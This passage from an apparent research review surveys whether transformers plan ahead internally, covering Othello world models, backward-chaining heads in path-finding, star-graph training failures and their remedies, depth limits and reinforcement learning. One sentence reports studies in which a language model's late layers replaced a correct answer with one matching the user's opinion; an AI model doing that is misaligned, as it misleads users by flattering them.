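Studies of the board game Othello, sometimes cited alongside these results, show that transformers can track the current board, not that they look ahead. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of random legal moves without showing it a board. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time. Probes could read the state of each square from its activations, and when Li and colleagues edited this internal board, the predicted moves changed to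 fit the new position. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and that adding a single vector can flip a disc on the internal board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found board representations in seven language models they trained on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

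This is good evidence of a world model, meaning an internal representation of the situation that produced the text. But whether a move is legal depends only on the present board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. Neither step involves a later position, and the training games were random, so there was no strategy to learn. Leela, by contrast, receives the position as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the board, and the moves found inside it have not been played yet.

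### Climbing back from the goal

Researchers understand path-finding in trees much better than Leela's look-ahead, which nobody has fully explained. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on 150,000 random 16-node trees. The input lists the tree's edges, then the goal and the root, and the model has to write the path from the root to the goal. It found the correct path in 99.7% of unseen trees.

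Suppose the edges include 1→4, 1→7, 4→9, 4→2, 9→8 and 9→5, and the model has to get from 1 to 8. Before writing anything, it works as follows:

1. In layer 1, the head copies the start of each edge to the position of the edge's end, so the position of "8" in 9→8 now contains both numbers. It also copies the goal, 8, to the last position in the input.
2. In layer 2, the last position looks for the edge that ends in 8 and copies its start, 9.
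3. In layer 3, it looks for the edge that ends in 9 and copies 4.
4. In layer 4, it looks for the edge that ends in 4 and copies 1, which is where the path begins.

The model now has the whole route and writes "4". Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in steps 2 to 4 deduction heads. Like induction heads, they find an earlier occurrence of the current token, but they copy the token before it instead of the one after it. Each step is ordinary recall, but chaining the steps from the goal produces a plan, in which a node three steps away determines the next token.

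Working backwards is also easier because each node in a tree has only one parent, so the model never has to choose between branches. If it started from the root, it would have to choose at nodes 1, 4 and 9.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should not make the model worse. The model kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five steps, the most that six layers can climb when the first is used to prepare the edges.

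For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and the last position then joins them. For example, if one position holds the path from A to B and the last holds the path from B to the goal, the model has the whole route. Replacing the stored paths with those from another tree had no effect on routes of up to four steps and a large effect on routes of more than five. When this method fails, the last two layers favour any next node that isn't a dead end.

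Researchers have found planning in recurrent networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. These networks, by contrast, can reuse the same layers for further steps.

### Measuring the horizon and the paths not taken

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. The method in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, which compresses activations into short codes, is automated. The researchers take one code for the whole prompt and one for the final-layer activations at each later token, then calculate the mutual information between the two:

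I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. If the codes are unrelated, the result is zero. If each has two equally likely values and they always match, the result is log 2. The compression discards information, so the researchers only compare values within an experiment and don't treat them as a direct measure of planning.

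They trained models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on separate tasks. With an artificial grammar, the value fell to about a fifth within ten tokens, while in path-finding it stayed comparatively high along the whole route. On routes with two nodes between start and goal, the prompt revealed more about the second of these than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work back from the goal, as Brinkmann's model did, but they didn't trace a circuit.

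Each path-finding problem had two correct routes and a decoy. For problems the model solved, the researchers measured how much the prompt's code revealed about the correct route it didn't take, then divided this by the figure for the decoy. A ratio above one means that the model kept more information about the other correct route. They compared ordinary training with multi-token training, in which the model predicts several upcoming tokens at once:

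| Training | Ratio, 4-node routes | Problems solved | Ratio, 6-node routes | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The ratio was above one in every case but much smaller on longer routes. Neither kind of training was consistently better.

A high ratio doesn't mean the model compared the two routes. A model that works back from the goal could trace both correct routes without reaching the decoy. The code may also reflect only which nodes connect, the first alternative to planning that Sion lists. The researchers didn't test whether changing the stored information would change the choice of route.

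### What carries over to language models

These studies show that a transformer can learn to plan within a single forward pass. Language models have some of the same mechanisms. Induction heads perform the same kind of lookup as deduction heads, and Gemma-3-27B stores a rhyme at a line break much as the tree model stores partial paths at commas. The limit on planning depth should also apply to language models, although storing partial results in parallel could extend it.

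We can't infer from these results how often language models use such a mechanism, because language-model training rewards it much less. Leela learned to match the results of a search through future moves, so every training example reflected the value of looking ahead. The tree model could devote nearly all its layers to one procedure, and choosing even the first step required working out the whole route. On ordinary text, Wu and colleagues' myopic GPT-2 model did almost as well as a normal one.

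The inputs were also unusually convenient. Leela has a fixed position for every square, so researchers knew where to look for a future move. The tree model used one token for a node at the start of an edge and a different token for the same node at the end. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed this model only on edges listed from the bottom of the tree upwards. A language model has to extract the connections from sentences before it can follow them. Both teams caution against drawing conclusions about general language models from their results.

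The observation that a model can find a solution but fail to use it may apply more directly to language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a language model's middle layers contained the correct answer, but its late layers replaced it with a wrong one that matched false examples in the prompt or the user's opinion.

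## Why can next-token training fail to teach planning?

Ordinary next-token training taught the tree model to work back from a goal. But on an even simpler path-finding puzzle, models trained the same way end up guessing. They learn to predict most steps of an answer from the step before, which teaches them too little about the one step that needs a plan. Small changes to the training data can make the puzzle learnable, so researchers disagree about whether the failure shows a general weakness in next-token training.

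### A puzzle with one hard step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the puzzle as a minimal task that requires looking ahead. A star graph has a start node and several branches of equal length. The model receives the graph, the start and a goal at the end of one branch, and has to write the path from start to goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three branches:

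- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3

The model receives only a shuffled list of edges, such as 2→7, 4→9, 10→6, 4→5, 8→2, 1→3, 5→10, 4→8, 9→1. The start, 4, and the goal, 7, follow the list. The correct answer is the path 4, 8, 2, 7.

The hard step is choosing 8. Nodes 8, 5 and 9 all follow the start, and their branches are equally long, so the model can't tell them apart by looking only at nearby nodes. It has to find the edge that ends in 7, which starts at 2, and then the edge that ends in 2, which starts at 8. Each extra node in the branches adds another lookup, and the model has to finish them all before it writes the first node after the start. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) points out that a seemingly simple next-token prediction therefore depends on the whole branch.

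The remaining steps are easy. The only edge that starts with 8 leads to 2, and the only edge that starts with 2 leads to 7. Something like an induction head can follow these edges without using the goal.

### The Clever Hans shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training goes wrong in stages:

1. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each node with the correct earlier nodes in its input. It soon learns to predict 2 by looking up the edge that starts with 8. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's unintended cues.
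2. The loss on the later nodes falls to almost zero. These nodes could have taught the model how the path leads back from the goal, but it now predicts them without using the goal at all.
3. Only the first node after the start still produces errors. To predict it, the model has to chain several lookups, and a chain with one wrong lookup does no better than a guess. Training therefore gets no sign that the model is coming closer.
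4. The model picks a branch at random and follows it perfectly, for example by writing 4, 5, 10, 6. With d branches, it is right 1 time in d.

The third stage is a search problem. If each of k lookups could be any of c operations, there are cᵏ possible chains. With 10 operations and 4 lookups, there are 10,000 chains, and only one works. A model biased toward repeating the same operation would have only 10 chains to try, an exception Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge.

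Next-token training can teach a model to prepare for later predictions, as it did when a transformer learned to store sines for later use. In the star graph, however, later predictions need no preparation, because the previous node is enough to predict the next one.

In the star graph, the model never learns the plan. This differs from the more familiar criticism of next-token models, that small errors add up over a long output, as they do in state tracking. A model that makes such errors may still have learned a good plan, and a program that checks its output could help it recover.

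### What the experiments found

To test their argument, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node labels drawn at random from 100 numbers, and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. A small GPT model trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and the recurrent model Mamba all did no better than chance. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 Large, counting the start as part of the path:

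| Branches, nodes per path | Chance | Ordinary training | First node only | Path hidden | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2, 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5, 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10, 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20, 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

In a test for the shortcut, each model received a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as its first step. On graphs with up to ten branches, the models then followed that neighbour's branch to the end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

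In the "first node only" condition, the model had to predict just the node after the start, and it still failed. The shortcut therefore leaves the model with a problem that is hard to learn even in isolation, rather than actively interfering with learning that node.

In the "path reversed" condition, the model wrote 7, 2, 8, 4 instead of 4, 8, 2, 7. Each step then required only a single lookup, and GPT-2 Large learned the task almost perfectly. The model can therefore learn to follow edges backwards, but under ordinary training it fails to learn to follow several of them in its activations before writing anything.

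Teacherless training, the "path hidden" condition, replaces the correct path in the input with identical dummy tokens, so the model has no previous node to look up. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it worked backwards. This result is the best evidence that the shortcut was using up a useful training signal. But models are hard to train this way. Mamba never learned the task, and the small GPT model learned only the simplest graph.

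### Is the shortcut really to blame?

Frydenlund first asked whether the way the graph is written makes the puzzle hard. The causal mask lets information travel only forwards through the edge list, so a model needs one rule for when 8→2 comes before 2→7 and another for when it comes after. When Frydenlund kept each branch's edges together and in order, and put the question before the graph, a small transformer learned the task in all 11 runs for every number of branches from two to five. However, that version has its own shortcut, because the right first node is always the same distance before the goal in the list.

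The same kind of model never succeeded when the edges were shuffled, although Frydenlund proved that a transformer with a causal mask can represent a solution. A larger model without the mask succeeded in at least 91% of runs when its training included the same graphs with different goals. The mask therefore seems to cause some of the difficulty.

In a follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) got ordinary causal models to learn the task with shuffled edges. One of the simplest methods was to vary the goal. In the example, training would include the paths from 4 to 8 and from 4 to 2 as well as from 4 to 7. The model can just copy the goal when it is 8, but needs one lookup when it is 2 and two when it is 7. It can learn the short problems first and extend the same procedure to the longer ones.

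Training on branches of different lengths also worked. In both cases, the model was still trained with ordinary next-token loss and could still use the Clever Hans shortcut. Frydenlund concludes that training must break the problem into smaller parts but need not prevent the shortcut. In the original puzzle, the later nodes could have provided those smaller problems, but the shortcut lets the model predict them without solving anything. This may also explain why the tree model succeeded, since its training included paths of different lengths.

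Frydenlund goes further and argues that planning isn't the hard part. In one test, models had to start by listing each branch's first node together with its last, which doesn't require choosing between branches. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could list the first nodes but couldn't match them with the right last nodes, so the difficulty seems to lie in reconstructing a branch from its edges. But in this puzzle, reconstructing the branch from the goal is most of what planning requires.

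Branch length also matters. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) found that a small transformer could learn from right answers alone to choose the first node when branches had three nodes after the start, but not when they had four. Four was the shortest length in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments.

These results disprove the claim that next-token training can't teach a causal transformer this task, but they don't show that it teaches it well. Frydenlund used at most five branches, and every method became less reliable as the number or length of branches increased.

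### Does the problem extend to ordinary text?

The argument that next-token training has a general problem with planning relies on tasks that nobody can break into smaller parts for the model. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a story in which Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to be a double agent. The writer had to think of this explanation before writing the betrayal. During training, a model sees the betrayal first and can use it to predict the explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that such a model would write arbitrary twists and then force explanations onto them. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text generation.

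Frydenlund expects the problem to be weaker or absent in more complex tasks. Every star graph in the original experiment has the same shape, the labels mean nothing, and there are no easier versions to learn from. Ordinary text differs in all three ways. For example, choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next is a plan that covers a single word. A model could learn many such short plans and extend them.

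Evidence of planning in language models partly supports both views. Some of these models plan even though most of their training is next-token prediction, so such training doesn't make planning impossible. But the open models' plans for rhymes seem to cover only the last few words of a line. Ordinary text may contain plenty of easy planning problems but do little to train models to solve harder ones.

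### When the model already knows the graph

Next-token training can also succeed on star graphs when the graph is stored in the model's weights instead of given in its input. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a transformer on one huge star graph in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025). Some training examples were single edges, in both directions. In others, the model was given the end of a branch and had to produce the path to it from the start. They tested the model on about a quarter of the branches, which they had left out of the path examples.

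On these unseen paths, which were 6 to 10 steps long, the model chose the right first node with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. It succeeded even when the path examples trained it only on the first node, the prediction that models failed to learn when the graph was in their input.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this by how the model stores the edges. It could keep them as a table of separate facts and look up one after another. But training also moved the embeddings of nodes on the same branch closer together. If Φ(v) is the embedding of node v, the closeness of two nodes is roughly the dot product of their embeddings:

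closeness(v, goal) = Φ(v) · Φ(goal)

The model can then choose the neighbour of the start that is closest to the goal, which takes one comparison instead of a chain of lookups. Models failed at the task when the researchers froze the embeddings to prevent this arrangement. The arrangement formed even when the model learned only single edges and never saw a path.

This weakens the case that the next-token loss alone causes the failure, because the same loss worked once the model had a better way to represent the graph. But the model develops this representation over many training steps, so it can't help with a new graph that appears in a prompt.

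### Other ways to train

Most of the proposed remedies make the model predict part of the path without seeing the node just before it. The table shows what each one does with the path 4, 8, 2, 7, and how well it worked on graphs with five branches and five nodes per path, unless stated otherwise:

| Method | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the path | Predict 8, 2 and 7 from the graph alone | 99% with GPT-2 Large |
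| Reverse the path | Write 7, 2, 8, 4 | Almost 100% |
| Predict in any order | For example, predict 2 when 7 is visible and 8 is hidden | 100% with two branches |
| Insert a future goal | Write 2 as a goal after the start, then the path | 100% |
| Predict several tokens at once | At 4, predict 8 and also the nodes after it | Failed with up to four tokens |
| Rank upcoming tokens | At 4, score 8 above 2, and 2 above 7 | 100% |

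The results come from different models and amounts of data, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For example, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tested two earlier methods and got worse results than the original papers did. It attributes the difference to training on a fixed set of 200,000 graphs instead of generating new ones for every training step.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, hid a random share of the tokens in each example, from none to all, and trained the model to fill them in. Over many examples, the model learns to predict any part of the path from any other part. On a graph with two branches, ordinary next-token training scored 50%, and training with an added reversed copy of every sequence scored 49%. Reversed copies teach the model to write paths backwards, but not to trace a path backwards internally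 before writing it forwards.

This flexibility makes training harder, because the model must learn many kinds of prediction at once. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports strong accuracy for a similar method on the graph with five branches, but training was unstable across eight runs that differed only in their random starting point.

**Future goals.** *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the training text. In half of the examples, a later part of the path was copied to just after the start, between two special markers. The copy omits the first node of the branch and usually the goal too. In the example, the model would have to predict 2 before seeing 8, and predicting 2 takes one lookup back from 7. It could then find 8 with one more lookup back from 2.

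With this method, Llama-3.2-1B solved graphs with 2, 5 and 20 branches and five nodes per path, even when it wrote the path without first stating a goal. On graphs with two branches and ten nodes per path, it still needed a written goal. Its accuracy stayed at 50% when it wrote the path directly but reached 91% when it first wrote its own goal.

Multi-token prediction adds output layers that predict tokens further ahead. At the start node of a path, these layers have to predict later nodes without seeing the ones in between, which should encourage the model to work back from the goal. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a circuit that does this in a simplified transformer, and argues that multi-token training produces it while next-token training can't.

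Training a model to predict several upcoming tokens doesn't always teach it to plan. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), small transformers that predicted up to four tokens failed on the graph with five branches and five nodes per path. A model that instead learned to rank tokens by how soon they would appear solved it perfectly. Ranking may be easier because the model doesn't have to predict exactly which token appears at each later position. Frydenlund independently found that a similar ranking method worked better than treating all upcoming nodes as equally important.

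### Larger models and other tasks

A larger pretrained model can solve some star graphs without any of these changes. Thankaraj and colleagues trained two Llama-3.2 models with ordinary next-token prediction. On graphs with five nodes per path and either two or five branches, the 3B model reached 100% accuracy, while the 1B model stayed at chance. The 3B model did no better than chance with 20 branches, or with two branches and ten nodes per path. It may have learned something useful in pretraining, which Bachmann and Nagarajan had listed as a possible exception to their argument.

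Some evidence also comes from tasks other than path-finding. On three-digit addition, Bachmann and Nagarajan found that a small model learned from fewer examples with teacherless training than with ordinary training, although writing the answer backwards worked better than either. Thankaraj and colleagues trained models to write out the steps of an algorithm that finds groups of nodes in a graph that can all reach one another. On the largest problems, inserting randomly chosen future steps into the training text raised accuracy from 27% to 48%, or to 51% when the model first wrote a future step of its own.

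Some developers already train large models to predict more than the next token. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3 used a form of multi-token prediction, and that training signals about future tokens can help models learn more from the same data. This greater efficiency isn't evidence that the models plan, however. Models trained to predict only the next token also hold a good deal of information about later tokens, and *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) describes fine-tuning that uses this information to produce several tokens at once.

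Story writing is the closest test of Bachmann and Nagarajan's original worry. Thankaraj and colleagues trained a model on simple children's stories, some with a later sentence inserted early as a goal. When they gave the trained model a goal, GPT-4 rated its stories better than those of an ordinary model prompted with examples 77% of the time. When both models wrote without a goal, GPT-4 rated the trained model's stories better only 40% of the time. The training made the model better at writing towards a goal it was given, but there was no sign that it planned better by itself.

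## How many planning steps can be learned from right answers alone?

Language models trained only on right answers to problems of one fixed depth learn to plan about three to five steps ahead without writing out the steps. Small models can learn many more steps if their training also includes easier problems. The main obstacle therefore seems to be finding a planning method rather than carrying it out.

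### Training on the hard step alone

Xu and colleagues train the model to name only the first node on the path through a star graph, which is the one hard step. With no later nodes to predict, the model can't use the Clever Hans shortcut. Each model trains on graphs of a single depth, so it can't learn to solve shallower graphs first and then move on to deeper ones.

The number of planning steps is the number of nodes in each branch after the start, so the path 4, 8, 2, 7 has three steps. The study leaves out two-step graphs because they require no planning. On the path 4, 8, 7, for example, the model could find the edge that contains 7 and copy the other node, much as an induction head does.

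Because guessing works less often with more branches, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score, where k is the number of branches:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect answers give 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

The experiments used graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A model has "latent planning capacity" at a given depth if, for at least one of these branch counts, its accuracy reaches a threshold that guessing would reach less than once in 100,000 tries. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, that threshold is 26%.

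### A ceiling that rises slowly

The table shows how many of the five branch counts each model learned at each depth. Xu and colleagues trained the first model from scratch and fine-tuned the others. A dash means they didn't test that depth.

| Model | Training graphs | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6M parameters) | 100,000 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
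| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Larger models handled more branches, but going from 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two steps. The small transformer still failed at four steps when it had 32 layers instead of 8. Graph size can't explain the limit, because GPT-4o solved three-step graphs with 31 nodes but failed on six-step graphs with 13. Planning for a single word improved much more clearly with model size in the Qwen models that Hanna and Ameisen tested.

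The exact ceiling is less certain. At five steps, GPT-4o learned every branch count except four, while Qwen3-32B learned only four and five. Nothing about the task makes four branches harder than both three and five, so chance in training probably decided some of these results. GPT-4o also trained on only 100 graphs per setting because of the cost. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise its ceiling but doubt that data alone would remove it, since models went from near-perfect answers to guessing when the depth increased by one step.

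Outside researchers can't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues put three solved graphs in its prompt and turned off its written reasoning. GPT-5.4 reached seven steps and failed at eight. Without the examples it reached five, although it scored slightly above chance at six. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because GPT-5.4's original training may have included easier versions of the problem. Newer models may do better. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes an arithmetic test in which GPT-6 Astra managed roughly three times as many unwritten steps as the other OpenAI models.

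### Guessing first, then a sudden jump

The small transformer learned in two stages. It first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which brought its accuracy to chance. After a plateau, it either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs. When it memorised, the training loss kept falling while the loss on new graphs rose. With ten branches, it didn't complete even the first stage. The fine-tuned models also learned in two stages, and when they failed, it was always in the second.

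To see how the successful models found the answer, Xu and colleagues measured how the last input token divided its attention among the edges. Equal attention to all edges would put a share of 1/k on the right path. On graphs with three or more branches, the share was well above 1/k when the small transformer had learned the task and close to 1/k when it had not. Early layers attended to the goal, and later layers attended to points further back along the path, towards the start.

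This looks like the procedure Brinkmann and colleagues found in their tree model, which also worked backward from the goal. The evidence is weaker here because Xu and colleagues looked at attention weights without changing them. With two branches, attention was split about evenly, although the model had learned the task. The model may have followed one branch forward and chosen the other if the first didn't lead to the goal.

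### Discovering a strategy and executing it

Models trained on six-, seven- or eight-step graphs never did better than guessing. Yet a strategy learned on five-step graphs worked above chance at up to eight steps, though accuracy fell as the paths grew longer. The models could therefore carry out some plans at depths where training on right answers hadn't taught them to plan.

The models' mistakes on longer paths support this. They often named a node on the correct branch that was too close to the goal, as if they had traced the path back but stopped early. Guessing would not favor these errors, which made up 95% of the mistakes by Qwen2.5-7B, a model trained on three-step graphs.

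Saparov, Kim and He had already shown in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) that small transformers can search much further. They trained a six-layer model to name the next node on a route through graphs with up to 41 nodes. They spread the training problems evenly over depths of up to 20 steps, and the model became nearly perfect at every depth. When they generated the training graphs at random instead, most problems needed only one or two steps, and the model did poorly on problems that needed five.

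Six layers can search 20 steps because the model can cover more than one step per layer. Each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from that node. Suppose node 1's set contains 3, and node 3's set contains 5. When node 1's position attends to node 3's, it adds 5 to its own set. Each such merge can double the distance covered, so five merges could in principle turn single links into a route of 32 steps.

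Mixed training has limits too. A model trained on depths of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing deeper. As Saparov and colleagues increased the maximum graph size, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger models didn't learn the task more easily.

Xu and colleagues argue, much as Frydenlund did, that the mixture of depths let these models extend a short procedure to longer problems. This is plausible, but Saparov and colleagues' model also differed in having no causal mask and in training on 883 million examples, compared with 100,000 for Xu and colleagues' small transformer.

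Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, more directly compared training with and without easier examples. In their task, the model has to combine facts from the prompt with facts it learned in training. For example, a prompt might state that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To say which day John plays, the model has to recall that a quarterback plays football. A standard transformer learned a four-step version of the task when trained on a mixture of one-, two- and four-step examples, but failed when trained on four-step examples alone.

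They also showed mathematically that a transformer with log₂k + 1 layers can carry out k steps, so five layers are enough for 16 steps. But a learner that sees only the final answers, and works from averages over many examples as gradient descent roughly does, needs computing time or data that grows exponentially with k. If the training data also includes easier problems, both grow only as a power of k.

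The easier problems help because the layers learn in order. Until the first layer has learned one-step problems, it passes on an uninformative uniform average, and the layers above it get almost no gradient. One-step examples train the first layer, and then two-step examples can train the second. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves a stronger result for another method that builds long computations from shorter ones. The number of examples that method needs grows more slowly than any fixed power of the computation's length.

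### Why an almost correct chain gets no credit

The parity problem is the standard example of a task in which partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A model sees a string of bits and has to say whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd or even number of 1s. Suppose the subset is bits 1, 3 and 4. A model that has found only bits 1 and 3 is right exactly half the time, no better than guessing, until it also finds bit 4.

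Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how little the gradient reveals in this case. With d bits there are 2ᵈ possible subsets. They measured how much the gradient would vary if a different subset were the right one:

variance of the gradient ≤ G² / 2ᵈ

G is a limit on how strongly the model's output responds to changes in its weights. With 30 bits, the denominator is over a billion, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is right, and following it can't lead the model to the right one. In experiments, a small network made no visible progress at about 30 bits, even though it was large enough to represent the solution.

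Kim and Suzuki (2024) point out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that ordinary algebra can find the hidden subset from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, so the data do contain the answer. The difficulty comes from learning by averaged gradients.

A chain of lookups in a star graph poses a similar problem, except that it needs the same kind of lookup at every step, while each bit in a parity problem has to be found separately. The parity results help explain why training gets stuck, but they don't predict that it will get stuck at four steps or at six.

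### Supplying the intermediate steps

Training can avoid the problem by also scoring the intermediate steps. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) were the first to prove, in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, that this can make an unlearnable task learnable for a neural network. They studied recurrent networks, and Kim and Suzuki extended the result to a simple one-layer transformer.

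Suppose the hidden subset contains 8 of 16 bits. There are 12,870 such subsets, and the final answer alone barely distinguishes them. With intermediate targets, the model instead works through a tree:

1. It computes the parity of each of four pairs of bits.
2. It combines these four results into two.
3. It combines the last two into the answer.

Each target now depends on only two earlier values. For the first target, the model must pick one pair out of 120, and the gradient points clearly to the right bits. Kim and Suzuki proved that their transformer can learn the whole task in one gradient update if it sees the correct earlier results during training.

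That is teacher forcing, which caused the trouble in the original star graph. It helps here because each target is part of the calculation that leads to the answer. In the star graph, a model can predict the later nodes without doing that calculation.

Wies and colleagues also showed how much errors can build up when the model relies on its own earlier results. The final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates at the separate steps. If each of seven steps fails 0.1% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 0.7% of the time. Their result covers any problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, provided that training includes enough of the intermediate results.

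As a control, Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards from the goal, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had, but ending with the first node. The fine-tuned open models converged after about 20 training updates and reached an average skill of at least 0.99 on 20-step graphs. The small transformer solved most settings too, but failed on some graphs with many branches.

This control both gives the model the intermediate steps in training and lets it write them down when it answers. The result therefore shows that the task is easy to teach in written form, but not that the models could carry out 20 steps in their activations.

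A further experiment better separates discovering a strategy from executing it. After the small transformer had learned to write the steps, Xu and colleagues removed them from its training answers one at a time, starting with those nearest the goal, until the model named the first node directly. It then solved six-step graphs with two branches, compared with three steps when trained on right answers alone. With three or more branches, it still failed beyond three steps. Teaching the steps therefore helped the model discover a longer latent strategy, but its capacity to execute one was also limited.

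### Does reinforcement learning change the pressure to plan?

Most leading models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This changes the incentive in a task like the full star graph, because a model that has to write the whole path itself and is rewarded only for reaching the goal gets no reward for following the wrong branch perfectly.

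But a stronger incentive doesn't necessarily give training a clearer signal. Most reinforcement learning of language models uses a method called policy gradient. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved that if right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the basic form of this method is the same as ordinary training on the model's own correct answers. When the answer is a single node, these are the same right answers that a labelled dataset would contain. A lucky guess also gets the same reward as a planned choice, so reinforcement learning should face the same obstacle.

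Reinforcement learning has an advantage when there are many correct outputs to discover. Wang, Shen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to write paths through a 100-node graph that it had to learn from examples. Ordinary training mostly taught it which nodes tended to appear together. With reinforcement learning, the model found correct paths that were missing from its examples, and these became new training data. Its paths also grew less varied, even after it had solved every training problem.

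Rewards for intermediate steps helped here too. In Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each possible move, scoring only the finished path gave biased estimates. The bias disappeared when the researchers penalised each move along a link that didn't exist and rewarded the model for reaching the goal. This version also kept the paths varied.

A model that is free to write out its steps may also learn that doing so earns more reward. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to find the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples showed every intermediate result, and the rest gave only the answer. After next-token training, the models had learned to work through the steps but usually gave only an answer, which was a guess. Reinforcement learning quickly raised their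 accuracy from chance to 100%, while their answers grew from 1 token to 50.

Training only on right answers can make long answers more common if they are right more often than short ones. Suppose 25% of a model's answers are long and always right, while the other 75% are short and right half the time. If training keeps only the right answers, 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375), or 40%, of them are long. If the model then gives long answers 40% of the time, the next two rounds raise the share to 57% and then 73%. Tsilivis and colleagues found similar behaviour when they trained Llama models on mixtures of long and short solutions to maths problems.

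In this experiment, reinforcement learning strengthened a written method that the model already used some of the time. It didn't teach the model to compute the parity of 50 bits internally. Penalising long answers would favour planning in the activations, but it wouldn't necessarily help a model learn how to do it. Reinforcement learning explores by sampling different tokens, so it can try different written plans. It has no comparable way to try different internal computations, which have to improve through the gradient.

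## How much can a model work out without writing anything down?

The leading models of late 2025 could often combine two remembered facts without writing anything down, sometimes three, and hardly ever four. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can work out much more this way on some tasks. When it answers immediately, it solves about half of the competition maths problems that would take a strong student half an hour.

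### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each such step a hop. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes both hops in one forward pass:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city.
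3. Together, these activate the features that raise the score of "Austin".

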